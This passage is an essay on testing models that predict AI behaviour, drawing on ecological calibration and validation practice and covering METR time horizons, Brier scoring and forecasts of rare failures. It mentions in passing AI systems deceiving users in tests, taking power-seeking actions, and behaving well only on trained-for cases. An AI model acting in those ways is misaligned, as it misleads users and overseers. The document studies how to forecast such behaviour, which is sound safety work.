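# Calibration and validation splits from ecology as a test of models of AI behaviour

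## How ecologists separate fitting a model from testing it

Calibration and validation are two steps in building a mathematical model of a natural system. In calibration, the modeller adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers its equations leave open, until its output agrees with a set of observations. In validation, the modeller compares the output with observations not used in calibration and judges whether the agreement is good enough for the model's intended use. Ecologists have argued about validation since the 1960s. People use ecological models to manage forests and regulate pesticides, and a model that closely matches past observations can still predict the future poorly.

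Researchers who study AI safety face a similar problem. They write rules and curves that predict what AI systems will do, such as how often a system will deceive a user in a test. Here, "behaviour model" means such a rule or curve, and "AI system" means the trained AI whose behaviour it predicts. Applying the ecologists' practice to behaviour models is an argument by analogy and not an established method, so it has to start from what ecologists do and why.

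### Fitting the hare and lynx records

The usual teaching example is the Hudson's Bay Company's count of the snowshoe hare and Canadian lynx pelts it collected. In the early twentieth century, both counts rose and fell in cycles, with the lynx a little behind the hare. The yearly figures in *The Predator-Prey Case* show a hare peak of 76,600 pelts in 1913, followed by a lynx peak of 51,100 in 1915.

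In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote down a pair of equations that produce cycles of this kind. With u for the number of hares, v for the number of lynx and t for time, they are:

du/dt = αu − βuv

dv/dt = −γv + δuv

Here α is the rate at which hares multiply when there are no lynx, and γ is the rate at which lynx die off when there are no hares. The product uv represents encounters between the two. β sets how many hares die in those encounters, and δ sets how much the lynx population gains from them. The equations determine the general course of events, in which plentiful hares feed more lynx, the lynx reduce the number of hares, and then the lynx starve. How fast this happens and how high the peaks are depend on the four parameters and the starting populations, which nobody can measure directly.

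The modeller picks trial values for the parameters, solves the equations forward year by year, compares the curves with the pelt counts, and changes the values to shrink the mismatch. Bob Carpenter did this for the years 1900 to 1920 in a case study for Stan, a programming language for statistics. He used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter as well as a central one. The central values are α = 0.55, β = 0.028, γ = 0.80 and δ = 0.024, with populations in thousands of pelts. Taken literally, these values imply that hares without lynx would multiply by about 1.7 each year, and lynx without hares would fall to 45% of their number in a year. The two populations would stay constant only at about 33,000 hares (γ/δ) and 20,000 lynx (α/β).

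The fitted curves follow the record well, and roughly half the pelt counts lie inside the bands that should contain half of them. Carpenter calls this check "testing on the training data". He considers it a quick way to catch mistakes but does not trust it for a final evaluation of the equations.

### Why the error on fitted data is too small

That distrust has a partly arithmetic basis. If someone weighs ten hares and takes the average, no other number has a smaller total squared distance from those ten weights. The sample average is therefore closer to them than the true population average is, unless the two happen to be equal. An eleventh hare's weight had no influence on the sample average, so on average it will be further from it than the first ten are.

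For linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line or its many-variable equivalent, the size of the effect is known exactly. Let there be n observations, each the sum of a true value and random noise with variance s², and let the modeller choose k parameters to minimise the squared error. The expected mean squared error is then:

on the fitted data: s²(1 − k/n)

on fresh data at the same inputs: s²(1 + k/n)

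The n noise terms form a vector in n-dimensional space. By varying k parameters, the modeller can reach any point in a k-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the point nearest the data. The fit therefore absorbs the part of the noise vector that lies in the subspace. The squared length of that part is ks² on average, which leaves (n − k)s² as visible error, and dividing by n gives the first formula. The absorbed noise becomes error in the predictions, also totalling ks². Fresh observations add independent noise totalling ns², so the total squared error on them is (n + k)s².

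A model with 5 parameters fitted to 20 observations has an error of 0.75s² on those observations, but the modeller should expect an error of 1.25s² on fresh data, which is two-thirds more. With 20 parameters, the model would fit the observations perfectly, but its expected error on fresh data would be 2s².

Statisticians do use corrections such as adding 2ks²/n to the error on the fitted data, and these would remove the need for fresh data if their assumptions always held. The analysis of this error in the textbook *Probability for Data Science* assumes that the observations follow the linear model, that there are at least as many observations as parameters, and that the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. A modeller who tries six forms of equation and keeps the best has in effect fitted more than the published parameters, and it is hard to say how many more. If the equations are wrong,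 counting parameters does not show how large their errors will be under other conditions.

Wrong equations are a much bigger problem for the hare and lynx fit than too many parameters. The model has six fitted quantities, the four rates and two starting populations, and was fitted to 42 pelt counts. Because the equations are not linear, the formula is a rough guide at best, but it would put the error on new data only about a third above the error on the fitted data. Records from outside the fitted years show a more serious problem. Song and Levine (2025) point out in *Rigorous validation of ecological models against empirical time series* that over longer periods the cycle appears to run in reverse, as though the hares were eating the lynx.

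Nobody has settled what that reversal means. Song and Levine give four possible explanations. The equations may be wrong for both species, or for only one. They may also be right, but the data may reflect something living that they leave out, such as disease or the plants that hares eat, or a changing environment that altered the rates. Other explanations concern the counts. *An Inverse Problem* (2018) rejects the assumption that pelts track wild populations and derives the reversal from the trappers' harvest, while *Could sampling make hares eat lynxes?* examines sampling as a possible cause. Georgia Tech's *Evolution in Species May Reverse Predator-Prey Population Cycles* describes a study in which the cycle can reverse because predator and prey are both evolving.

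Hares also cycle where there are no lynx, as Carr (2005) mentions in passing in *Population cycles in Lynx & its prey*. This is perhaps the most serious problem for the equations, because it means that a good fit to the years 1900 to 1920 does not even establish that lynx drive the cycle. Models of other predators and prey have similar problems. Song and Levine count more than 40 published models of how a predator's feeding rate depends on the abundance of prey, and they attribute the number to a lack of tests that could eliminate any. They propose a test based on covariances.

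### The vocabulary, and the demand for independent data

Ecologists have never agreed on names for these steps. Rykiel (1996) tried to standardise the names in *Testing ecological models*, and his definitions are the most convenient to adopt.

- **Verification** shows that the program and the mathematics do what the modeller intended. Much of it is debugging.
- **Calibration** is the estimation and adjustment of parameters to improve the agreement between the model's output and a data set. (Forecasters use the word differently: they call a person well calibrated if the events to which that person gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.)
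- **Validation** shows that the model, within the domain for which the modeller built it, is accurate enough for its intended use.
- **Qualification** comes later. The modeller tries a validated model on new cases to find out how far its domain extends. A failure there restricts the domain but does not cancel the earlier result.

Rykiel does not mention fresh data in his definition of validation, but he traces the requirement for it to David Goodall, an ecologist who worked in the Desert Biome programme, part of a large American effort to model whole ecosystems. In 1972 Goodall proposed that the field data used to judge a model should be statistically independent of the data used to build it. He thought modellers should ask how good the predictions are rather than whether to accept or reject the model, and he expected any complex model to predict some variables well and others poorly. He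 also distinguished testing a model on one ecosystem from claiming that it holds for a range of them.

The programme put at least some of this into practice. Whitford (1971), in *Jornada validation site report*, described its field site in New Mexico as a validation site. Wielgolaski, Radford and Valentine (1974), in *Study on Generality of Desert Simulation Model by Using of Tundra Data*, tried a desert model on tundra, which is a severe case of qualification in Rykiel's sense.

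Arnold and de Wit (1976), in *Critical evaluation of systems analysis in ecosystems research and management*, borrowed a stricter scheme from Wigan, an engineer who modelled transport. Fitting sets the values inside each component of a model, and calibration then tunes how the components work together. Validation comes last and uses only data that played no part in setting up, fitting or calibrating the model. They added a restriction that modellers easily forget: modellers can validate only models of systems that repeat or recur, such as maize crops and peat bogs, because only then can they build the model on some instances and test it on others. They called models of unique systems, such as a particular estuary or the world as a whole, speculative, however much people trust them.

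By 1984 the forest ecologist Herman Shugart had made independent observations part of the definition of validation. The wording appears earlier in *Long-Term Dynamics of Forest Ecosystems*, a 1981 article by Shugart and West on computer models of forests. They use "verification" for testing whether a model can be made consistent with some set of observations, which Rykiel calls calibration. They define validation as agreement with observations independent of those used "to structure the model and estimate its parameters". The word "structure" rules out data that suggested the form of the equations as well as data used to set the parameter values, so a modeller who tried six forms and kept one can't validate the model with the data used to choose it.

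Shugart and West list tests of JABOWA, a forest model built by other researchers, that illustrate the difference. Its makers could adjust it to match the composition of forests in New Hampshire, which is a fairly weak result. The model also correctly predicted the elevation at which hardwoods give way to spruce and fir in the White Mountains, which is a stronger result. *Testing individual-based models of forest dynamics* describes a larger test of the same type on a later forest model, FAREAST. It compares the model's output with independent inventory data from 44 Russian forests and reports an average R² (the share of the variation in the measurements that the model accounts for) of 0.74 over 87 comparisons.

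Whether 0.74 is good depends on what the model is for, and Rykiel's main complaint was that modellers seldom say. He asked them to specify the model's purpose, the criteria it must meet, and the context in which it will operate before any test. The context includes assumptions so obvious that nobody writes them down. For example, a model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens may depend on the assumption that the volcano does not erupt, in which case a test in quiet years gives no support for using it after an eruption. As a first attempt at a common standard, Rykiel suggested that, for the variables that matter most, at least three in four outputs should lie inside the 95% confidence interval. He admitted that any such convention is arbitrary, as is the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

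### The objection that validation is impossible

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) criticised the terms "verification" and "validation" themselves in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. Their examples came from hydrology and geochemistry, and several concerned the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where calling a model "validated" could help justify a highly controversial decision.

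Oreskes and colleagues argue mainly from logic that one can prove a proposition true only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing from outside can interfere. Natural systems are open. The modeller knows the inputs incompletely, measures at one scale and computes at another, and relies on further assumptions to interpret the data. A prediction can fail because the theory or any of these assumptions is wrong, and it can succeed even if the theory is false. If a man promises to stay at home when it rains, a visitor who finds him at home cannot conclude that it is raining. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction succeeded is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in a model can cancel without anyone noticing. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions support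 a model, more strongly when they are numerous and varied, but never confirm it completely. They add, without elaborating, that the same probably holds for many biological, economic and "artificial intelligence models".

Oreskes and colleagues' other objection is practical, and it is a stronger argument against splitting data. Some hydrologists divided their observations in two, calibrated their models on the first part and compared the results with the second. Oreskes and colleagues say that the results usually match the second part poorly, so the modeller adjusts the parameters again, and the second part becomes calibration data too. They call the resulting agreement "forced empirical adequacy".

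Steppe, De Pauw and Lemeur (2008), in *Validation of a dynamic stem diameter variation model*, tested a model of water flow in trees on data they had not used to build or calibrate it, and the model failed. Following a suggestion of Rykiel's, they then recalibrated it with data on beech and oak from spring, summer and late summer. The model now passed both the visual and the numerical tests, but only with different parameter values for different parts of the season, and the values did not transfer from one part to another. Steppe and colleagues state this limitation plainly and urge caution. A reader could not have detected it from the final agreement between curve and data alone.

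In a post-audit, researchers compare a model's old forecast with what happened. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits of groundwater models in which no model had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, others had calibrated on records too short to show the range of conditions that could occur, and others had failed to anticipate a change in the system.

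In his reply, Rykiel accepts that no test shows a model is true, but denies that this matters for validation as he defines it. An engineer who declares a model valid claims only that it performs well enough for a stated use under stated conditions, which can be checked. A model with the wrong mechanism may predict well, and that is enough for some purposes. He also doubts that new words would help. Oreskes and colleagues preferred "confirmation", but Rykiel points out that dictionaries treat "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms.

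Rykiel's definition of "validation" is the better one, and the rest of the argument can use it. But his reply does not resolve the practical objection. He puts recalibration first among the options after a failed test, but does not say that the next test then needs new data because the data that exposed the failure can no longer serve as a test. The post-audits also limit what fitness for use can mean in forecasting, since the conditions under which the model passed may not last. Augusiak, Van den Brink and Grimm (2014), in *Merging validation and evaluation of ecological models to 'evaludation'*, go further and call a test on new data desirable but "neither sufficient nor necessary" for a model to be useful in decisions. That seems right for a model whose value lies in explaining a mechanism, but it is much less persuasive for one whose only purpose is to predict a number.

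### One fit in ecology, two with AI

The methods described so far assume that fitting a model does not change the system being modelled. Carpenter could change α from 0.50 to 0.55 without affecting the hares. In the volume that Arnold and de Wit edited, H. van Keulen described ecology as dealing with "dynamic systems that are not man-made". Arnold and de Wit contrasted biology with engineering, because a machine realises its engineer's idea, whereas a biological system in no sense realises a biologist's. They warned that engineering methods might therefore work less well in biology. The contrast also matters when methods from ecology are applied to engineered systems such as AI models.

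An analyst fits a model of AI behaviour by adjusting its parameters until it matches the observed conduct of some AI systems. Each AI system has also been fitted, by a developer who trained it. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters, often billions of them, until its output scores well on examples and criteria that the developer has chosen. The behaviour that the analyst measures is a product of this training.

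Suppose an analyst wants to predict the rate of deception in a certain test. The analyst fits a curve to the results of ten AI systems and sets aside the results of an eleventh. These are held-out data by the strictest ecological standard, because they influenced neither the form of the curve nor its parameters. But the developer of the eleventh system may have trained it on cases much like those in the test. The results are still held out from the analyst's model, and the prediction may be correct, but the low rate of deception may reflect practice on such cases and be a poor guide to what the system does elsewhere. Similarly, if a warden released and culled hares until the annual count matched a target, an ecologist could set aside half of those counts and predict them very well, but learn little about how hares live where nobody manages their numbers.

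## Writing down a prediction about AI behaviour and scoring it

An analyst who sets aside the results of an eleventh AI system can test a behaviour model on them only if the prediction already exists in writing. Once the results are in, a loose prediction such as "the system will rarely deceive users" fits almost any of them. A written record can fix in advance the purpose, criteria and context that Rykiel asked ecologists to specify. An invented one might look like this:

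| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour predicted | Whether the system makes a false statement to the user about work it has done, in the opinion of two graders |
| AI systems and settings | The next release from each of three developers, with web search, on office tasks in English |
| Fitting data | Results of ten earlier systems on 200 tasks, and every form of curve the analyst tried on them |
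| Score | Mean squared error of the forecast probabilities on 300 new tasks |
| Pass mark | An error at least 20% below that of a forecast equal to the ten systems' average rate; otherwise nobody uses the forecast in a release decision |

The behaviour is probably the hardest of these to pin down. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predicting AI performance and safety as a research area, illustrates one difficulty using six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5%. One system's failures can be predicted from how winding the road is. Another's depend on fog, two systems' depend on both, and the remaining two systems' follow no obvious pattern. A forecast of 62.5% would be right on average for all six, but would not help a passenger decide whether to set off into foggy mountains. The record therefore has to state whether the forecast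 is for a rate over many cases or for the outcome of each case.

People also easily mistake a measured behaviour for a trait. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees will stay. An employer who reads a low forecast as a sign of laziness has gone beyond the evidence. Similarly, a behaviour model that predicts the rate of false statements in a test has not measured honesty. Mukundan and colleagues also want institutions to say beforehand what they will do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the use or withdrawing the claim. That is sensible for behaviour models too, since a pass mark with no consequence is easy to ignore.

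### Prediction evaluations

Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes a formal exercise of this kind and calls it a prediction evaluation. His main example is a hypothetical licensing regime in which developers need a regulator's approval before they release high-risk AI systems. A developer submits its safety test results. Because users will put the system into far more situations than any set of tests can cover, the regulator wants to know how well the developer understands what lies beyond the tests. It proceeds as follows:

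1. The regulator builds new tests, which cover the same category of task as the developer's tests but with a wider variety of inputs.
2. It puts the developer in a controlled, monitored environment, where the developer cannot run the new tests on the system.
3. It gives the developer a detailed description of the new tests.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the system will succeed, yes or no.
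5. One of the two runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions. If the developer runs them, the regulator has to make sure that it does not alter the results to match.

The new tests might give the system different tools from those in the developer's tests, or include requests for help with different chemical weapons.

The exercise depends on the isolation, since a developer who can run the tests doesn't need to predict the results. As further limits, Chan suggests that the regulator could describe the tests only in outline, describe only some of them, or supply fewer initial results. It could also restrict the developer's time, computing power or access to the system. He leaves open how tight the limits should be, but they must not be so tight that even a well-understood system becomes unpredictable.

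Chan treats accuracy close to 50% as a poor result, which is what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers. That standard is far too easy to beat when the behaviour is rare. If a system does something dangerous in 2% of cases, a developer who always answers "no" is right 98% of the time without understanding the system. Chan's other suggestion works better. The regulator would compare the developer with a control group of people who know only basic facts about the system, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. The control group can also answer "no" every time, so the developer gains no credit for doing so.

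Chan is unsure that the exercise is worth the trouble. A developer who doubts that its test results generalise could run more tests. If those also come out safe, the developer may have good reason to trust the system even though some results surprised it. Accuracy may also vary too little to be informative, because if nobody can predict test results well, a low score is weak evidence about a particular developer. Running more tests seems to be only a partial answer, though. It widens the range of situations checked, but users will still go outside that range, and a developer's record of surprises is some evidence of what will happen there. Writing down a guess before a test that is going to happen anyway also takes very little effort. Chan suggests that developers begin with informal trials of this kind, which would also show whether accuracy varies.

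### The Brier score and the skill score

Yes-or-no answers throw information away. A developer who thinks a failure has a 10% chance and one who thinks it has a 45% chance both write "no". Probabilities keep the difference, and a common way to mark them is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of events, pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

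Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance, and two of them happen. Each event that happened adds 0.9² = 0.81, and each of the other eight adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 1.70, and dividing by ten gives 0.17. That beats the constant 50% forecast, but a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16. The skill score expresses such comparisons as one number:

skill score = 1 − (score ÷ baseline score)

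Against the 50% baseline, the skill is 1 − 0.17/0.25 = 0.32, so the forecaster removed about a third of the baseline's error. Against the 20% baseline, it is 1 − 0.17/0.16, or about −0.06, which is slightly worse than the baseline. An analyst who picks the baseline afterwards can therefore make the same forecasts look respectable or useless. The 20% baseline is also unfair if it comes from the ten outcomes, because nobody could have known it in advance. A fair baseline comes from the fitting data, such as the average rate among earlier AI systems.

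Ten events are also far too few:

| Forecast for every event | Score if two of ten happen | Score if one of ten happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A single event can reverse the order of the two best forecasts. If the true chance is 10% and the ten events are independent, two or more will happen about 26% of the time, and the correct forecast will then score worse than a forecast of 20%. With 100 events, this happens only about 4% of the time. The record therefore has to include both the pass mark and the number of events.

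The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Changing it to suit a regulator's priorities can destroy that property. Chan points out that underestimating a dangerous capability may harm society more than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. He worries that developers would respond by overestimating. For example, if the regulator triples the penalty whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by writing 25%. Chan suggests marking the developer's reasoning as well, or watching for consistent overestimates. A simpler answer is to keep the score unchanged and make the decision rule more cautious, for example by requiring extra safeguards when the forecast chance of harm reaches 5% instead of 10%.

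### Capability forecasts and METR's time horizons

Predictions of what AI systems can do have a much better public record than predictions of whether they will behave safely. Developers often predict capability with scaling laws, curves that relate performance to the computing power, data and number of parameters used in training. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions a company that wants to know, before training a very expensive system, how well it will perform. The company can fit the curve to small, cheap systems and score its prediction on the large one, which is a natural held-out test.

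The most closely watched forecasts, though, concern a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. In its simplest form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers adjust the software around each system on a small development set of tasks, then measure the system on a larger, separate set with six runs per task. Using separate tasks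 keeps the adjustments from inflating the result.

The forecasts come from a second behaviour model, built on this curve, in which the horizon of the best systems doubles at regular intervals. In March 2025, METR fitted it to systems released since 2019 and found a doubling time of about seven months. The fit included no systems released after that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that growth during 2025 had been consistent with the historical trend.

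Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, a rough forecast for November 2025 is 137 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, so the forecast was low by a factor of 2.1, or slightly more than one doubling. It still fell within METR's confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, which is wide enough to include any forecast between two and 21 hours.

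METR then changed its task suite, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the same two systems have horizons of 60 and 320 minutes, and the interval for the later one has shrunk to between 170 and 729 minutes. The same calculation now forecasts 146 minutes, which is below the interval. But the starting figure could be anywhere from 32 to 106 minutes, and a start near the top of that range would bring the forecast back inside, so neither this result nor the earlier one deserves much confidence.

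The revision also changed the measured horizons of AI systems that had themselves stayed the same. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Even on the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when the software for running tests changed, although random variation between runs may account for that. Because the horizons of older systems fell and those of newer ones rose, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A prediction about "the time horizon" therefore needs to include the version of the task suite.

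Individual forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes some earlier arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month, and METR measured its horizon at 138 minutes, less than a third of eight hours.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the opposite mistake. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. The leading system's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who by then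 worked at METR, decided that her forecast was much too low and raised it to over 100 hours.

That was a lot to conclude from one measurement with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also had other evidence. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. This also meant that the suite was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best systems, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Although Cotra had written down a target, a date and a range, nobody can reliably use that suite to score her median forecast of 24 hours. A forecast record for a fast-moving capability should specify what happens if the test becomes too easy before the forecast falls due.

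Forecasters also refit the trend as results arrive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that newly tested systems had kept to the faster trend visible since 2024. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Refitting is sensible, but those systems are now part of the calibration data, so only later releases can test the new estimates.

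The horizons have changed more than their growth rate when analysts vary the method. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, noted that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, without changing the growth rate. But an error that grew with task length could make the doubling time wrong. This could have happened if METR recruited stronger people for the harder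 tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

### From benchmark tasks to other work

Most people who quote the trend care more about ordinary work than about METR's tasks. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In November 2026, much more evidence became available about how far the results apply to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours.

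*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the charts badly mislead people about current abilities and the speed of progress.

The direction of that result is credible, since OpenAI also reports weaker performance on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. The size is less certain, partly because the METR side of the ratio was converted from scores on ECI, a general index of AI capability, rather than measured directly. It therefore contains the errors of another model of AI behaviour. An 80% standard is also very sensitive to impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody can do a quarter of the tasks employees hand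 over, no AI system can reach 80% at any task length. Rykiel would have called this a failure of qualification, which leaves the trend's record on METR's own tasks intact.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's latest results, points the same way and covers a wider set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remains exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer. AI systems do worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below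 the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". A forecaster can do little with two grades on a verbal scale, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had relied on time horizons for their forecasts, but in August 2026 they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". They had used it to estimate when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones, and it is unclear what horizon, if any, corresponds to that point. In the terms of the record, the behaviour they predicted was different from the one they wanted to know about. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers' work.

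### Predicting success on a single task

A behaviour model can get an average right and still miss most of what determines each outcome. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. An analyst who knows only the length of these tasks can do little better than forecast 50% for each, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who knew GPT-5's true chance of success on every task would score at most 0.083, so that knowledge would remove at least two-thirds of the error.

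METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, keeps human time as the main input but drops this assumption. Using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, he found that difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and 30 minutes and climbs steadily elsewhere. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the rapid growth in horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may reflect this, although growth did not slow once systems had passed this range.

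Fithian judged his estimates by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. His estimates did better than METR's under several proper scoring rules. This is good evidence of how well they fill gaps within a known set of tasks and systems, but weaker evidence of how well they would predict next year's systems or a different kind of task.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues replace the single measure of length with 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. A language model uses a detailed rubric to score each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. *Scales++* (2025), which borrows most of the scales, uses GPT-4o for this. A statistical predictor can then learn which demands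 a given AI system can handle and estimate its chance of success on a new question.

The held-out data here are new questions. To predict a new AI system's performance, the analyst would first have to give it a set of rated questions, much as Chan's developer starts from an initial set of results. Unlike METR's curve, which is based on task length, the predictor can distinguish between two tasks that take a person equally long but demand different things.

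The scales are still changing. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that the original levels rest on a rule of thumb, in which each step up means that about a tenth as many people in the world would succeed. They use data from school and reasoning tests to set the steps separately for each ability. Their validation tests how well a language model can estimate success rates in one human population from those in another. Their work could make the levels easier to interpret, but it does not test whether the scales predict what AI systems do.

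### Safety forecasts

Dangerous behaviour is usually rare, and ordinary scores barely separate good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If a behaviour occurs in one answer out of 10,000, a forecaster who says it never happens gets a Brier score of 0.0001. A forecaster who gives exactly the right probability every time gets 0.00009999, an improvement of 0.01%, which is too small for any realistic test to detect. A small test can also easily miss the behaviour altogether. If it occurs once in a million answers on average, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of producing an example, while a service that answers a billion queries would produce about a thousand.

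*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids waiting for examples of a behaviour. The method gives each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the AI system responds to it with that behaviour. This probability can be far above zero for a few queries and negligible for the rest. The analyst looks at the largest elicitation probability in a sample of queries and how it grows as the sample gets bigger.

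Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst of 1,000 has one in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 has one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of ten million queries will have a probability of about one in ten. So an analyst who has tested only 10,000 queries can predict that a serious failure is likely at a scale a thousand times larger. The pattern has to level off eventually because no probability exceeds 1, so the prediction depends on how well the fitted relation describes the extreme end of the distribution.

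Jones and colleagues report that the largest probabilities grow predictably. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries, for behaviours that included helping users with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. This tests the forecasts on data outside the fit, which is valuable for safety because developers always test fewer queries than they will serve.

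This test is also narrower than the one METR's time-horizon trend has faced. The extra data are more queries to the same AI system, whereas the trend has to predict a different system with each new release. Success therefore supports a claim about scale, for a given system and source of queries. Real users are a less stable source. Chan notes that they often find prompts that no evaluator had tried and that make systems behave in unintended ways. People who look for failures and share what works will reach the worst queries sooner than a forecast from ordinary traffic implies.

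Jones and colleagues hope that developers will use forecasts to find and patch rare failures before they happen, but this would make the forecasts harder to score in actual use. If a developer patches the predicted failures, they may never appear, and the forecast will look wrong. The fair comparison is with the unpatched system, so the analyst has to record the exact version and arrange for someone to keep it available for testing.

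## Choosing which data to hold out

The invented forecast record required a score on 300 new tasks, but new tasks can be nearly identical to those used for fitting. Suppose an analyst has 500 tasks built from 25 templates, with 20 tasks per template. Each template is a fixed outline, such as an assistant that cannot find a file and has to report to its user, and its tasks differ only in names, dates and wording. The analyst draws 200 tasks at random for fitting and holds out the other 300 for testing. On average, each template supplies eight fitting tasks and 12 test tasks. The chance that at least one template is missing from the fitting data is below one in 1,000.

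A behaviour model that only memorises the average result for each template will do well on this test. If half the variance in the results lies between templates and half within them, its mean squared error on the held-out tasks is 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56% of the total variance. (The 0.5/8 is there because each average comes from only eight tasks.) For a task from a 26th template, the behaviour model can only predict the overall average, and its error is about 102% of the variance. Under the random split, it appears to remove 44% of the error, although it has no skill on a new kind of task.

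The 300 held-out tasks also contain less information than 300 independent tasks would. *GYROval* (2026), which describes a test of cultural values in AI systems, uses a formula from survey statistics to calculate this effect. If observations come in groups of n, and members of a group correlate at ρ, the variance of the overall average is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be for independent observations. With groups of 12 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 6.5, so the 300 tasks contain about as much information as 46 independent ones.

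### Blocked splits

*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why ecological observations often resemble each other. They may be close in time, since a herd of antelope is usually about as large as it was last year. They may be close in space, as when lizards have spread from island to island and neighbouring islands have similar populations. They may come from members of the same group, such as hyenas that move together. Or they may come from species with shared ancestry, since closely related trees tend to tolerate drought equally well.

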